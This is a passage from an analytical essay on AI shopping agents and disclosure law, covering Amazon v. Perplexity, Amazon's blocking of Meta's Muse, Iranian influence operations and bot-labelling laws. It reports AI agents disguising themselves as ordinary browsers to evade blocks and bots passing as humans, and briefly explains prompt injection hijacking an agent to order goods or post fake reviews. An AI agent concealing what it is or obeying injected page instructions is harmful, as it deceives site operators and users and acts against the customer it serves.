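The opinion is narrow in other ways. The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They left open whether Perplexity might be liable for the Assistant's actions under tort law, which covers civil wrongs. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, the result might also differ for a more independent agent, or for one whose maker's servers contact a website directly.

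So a company can now reduce its legal risk by routing its agent through the customer's computer. That seems a poor basis for deciding who must identify themselves to whom. Amazon's lawyer pointed out at the hearing that the Assistant stops working without its connection to Perplexity. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* replies that Perplexity could have shipped a smaller AI model to run on the customer's machine, and that Amazon would have been little happier. It also notes that a vendor could use a customer's browser to send requests the customer never asked for, so the source of the traffic doesn't show who controls it.

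Contract law is Amazon's most obvious remaining route. In *Who's Really at the Keyboard?*, Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026) advise other retailers to ban unauthorized agents expressly in their terms. One precedent is LinkedIn's dispute with hiQ, a company that collected data from the networking site's public pages. The Ninth Circuit had found that hiQ was probably not breaking the hacking law, but a lower court later found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, partly by using fake profiles. Ropes & Gray note that the case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban.

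*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law. The complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If the disputed statement concerns how Comet reaches Amazon, it could reopen the question of access.

Amazon's terms bind its customers more clearly than they bind Perplexity. In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where the ruling leaves users. Amazon could in principle sue them instead of Perplexity, but a retailer would be reluctant to sue its own customers.

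### Was Perplexity entitled to keep quiet?

Amazon has a reasonable case for wanting to know which visits come from AI agents. Agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page and the agent follows them. A hijacked agent inside a customer's account could order goods for the attacker or post fake reviews, and Amazon could watch agents more closely if it knew which visits were theirs. EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* reports that Amazon also argued it has to filter out AI visits before charging advertisers. Advertisers pay for human attention, but they can be charged for an agent's visit if the agent doesn't declare itself.

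But Amazon would also profit from keeping agents out. An agent can ignore sponsored products and choose by price, which is one reason a customer might want one. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Perplexity complained of the "pervasive advertising" Amazon shows its customers. Educated Guesswork doubts that security alone explains the lawsuit, since every browser has security flaws and Amazon doesn't sue other browser makers.

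The blog also defends using the Chrome name. Websites often check which browser a visitor is using and withhold features from unfamiliar ones, so new browsers imitate established ones. Vivaldi and Brave, two small browsers built on the same software as Chrome, mostly use Chrome's string. Chrome's own string contains the words "Mozilla" and "Safari" for the same reason. The blog argues that if a shop could insist on a truthful name, it could also refuse any browser that blocks advertisements.

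EFF, which filed a brief supporting Perplexity, welcomed the ruling because large companies use hacking law to threaten people who build tools for users. The Knight First Amendment Institute called it a win for journalists and researchers who study online platforms. Both were mainly defending the right to use a tool without facing a computer-crime charge, which is different from a right to send a false name.

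Perplexity's position is weaker on that narrower point. The need to display pages properly explains why Comet might call itself Chrome, but not why it couldn't add a marker showing that the agent was active. Vivaldi also differs from Comet's agent because its users still click on links themselves. Perplexity kept presenting the agent as Chrome after Amazon had asked about it and blocked it, so it more likely omitted the marker because the marker would have kept the agent out.

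### Why a blanket ban encourages hiding

If Amazon blocks every agent that declares itself, an honest agent makes no sales. A disguised agent loses its sales only if Amazon catches it, so hiding is the better choice unless Amazon is certain to catch it or the operator also fears a lawsuit. If Amazon instead let declared agents in, with limits that cost them a tenth of their sales, and blocked only the disguised agents it caught, hiding would be the better choice only if Amazon caught fewer than one disguised agent in ten.

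Amazon seems able to detect some AI agents that don't identify themselves. In September 2026 it blocked Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, after Meta declined a request to remove Amazon from the service. Constantin reports that Amazon told reporters Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the assistant couldn't see people's passwords. Customers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a notice that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating terms they had accepted.

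Amazon's spokesperson compared shopping agents with food-delivery apps, which have to respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is fair if the agent is a business dealing with another business, but a shop has a weaker claim to know about an agent that is more like a customer's reading glasses. The Ninth Circuit took something close to the second view, though only for hacking law. Signed requests, described earlier, wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because Amazon could exclude an agent even more reliably with a signature than with a name.

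### Senders who don't fear the law

Government-backed propagandists have even less reason to reveal themselves. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns. According to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under the names of seven journalists the Iranian operators had invented. The operators' AI-written social media comments, however, seem to have attracted little attention.

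The bot laws would barely apply to this campaign even if its operators lived in California. The state defines a bot as an account that acts with little or no human involvement, and people were running these accounts. Article 50 has a separate rule for AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, but the fake journalists could have claimed its exemption for text that a human has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility.

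A label reading "AI-generated" might not have hurt the operators much, if the result from Gallegos and colleagues holds for propaganda. They most needed to hide that the reporters did not exist and that an Iranian operation was behind them. For this kind of sender, identifying the operator matters far more than identifying the machine, and only an editor who checked the reporters' identities was in a good position to identify the operator.

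OpenAI could close the operators' accounts, a penalty that no California court could impose. But the operators can open new accounts or switch to a model they run on their own computers, so they would probably lose little.

### Does a duty to disclose label only the honest?

Critics of disclosure laws argue that the bots most worth labelling will not comply. The labels on honest bots may also make the unlabelled ones more convincing. Suppose an online forum has 700 human members and 300 bots, none of them labelled. A reader who knows this should give any account a 70 per cent chance of being human. If 200 of the bots then label themselves to comply with a new law, 700 of the 800 unlabelled accounts are human. The reader should now give each unlabelled account, including those of the 100 remaining bots, an 87.5 per cent chance of being human.

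The law still helps readers in one way, because only 100 bots can now pass as human instead of 300. But readers also trust those 100 more, and how much harm that does depends on what the bots use the trust for. If the 200 labelled bots were giving out weather forecasts and the other 100 are running investment frauds, readers may be worse off overall because they are more likely to believe the frauds.

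Supporters reply that a duty to disclose gives the authorities grounds to punish bot owners who don't comply. Prosecutors may only have to show that a bot concealed what it was, rather than prove that its owner lied about a product and that customers lost money, although California's bot law still requires proof of intent. The laws on companion chatbots go further, and California's lets users bring cases themselves.

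The reply is convincing for businesses that sell to the public under their own names. An inspector can open a chat with a company's sales bot, ask whether it is human and keep the transcript. Since the company normally gives every copy the same instructions, one false answer is evidence about thousands of other conversations. The company also has assets to lose, and when lying gains it only a few dollars per conversation, modest enforcement is enough to make lying unprofitable. California has had this power since 2019 but has made little visible use of it, so the problem there is too few cases more than inadequate law.

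An inspector can't test a covert account in the same way, because nobody knows which of a forum's 800 unlabelled members to question. Even if the inspector picked the right one, a model playing a human character would probably answer convincingly, and the account's owner might be in a country that would never hand over the records.
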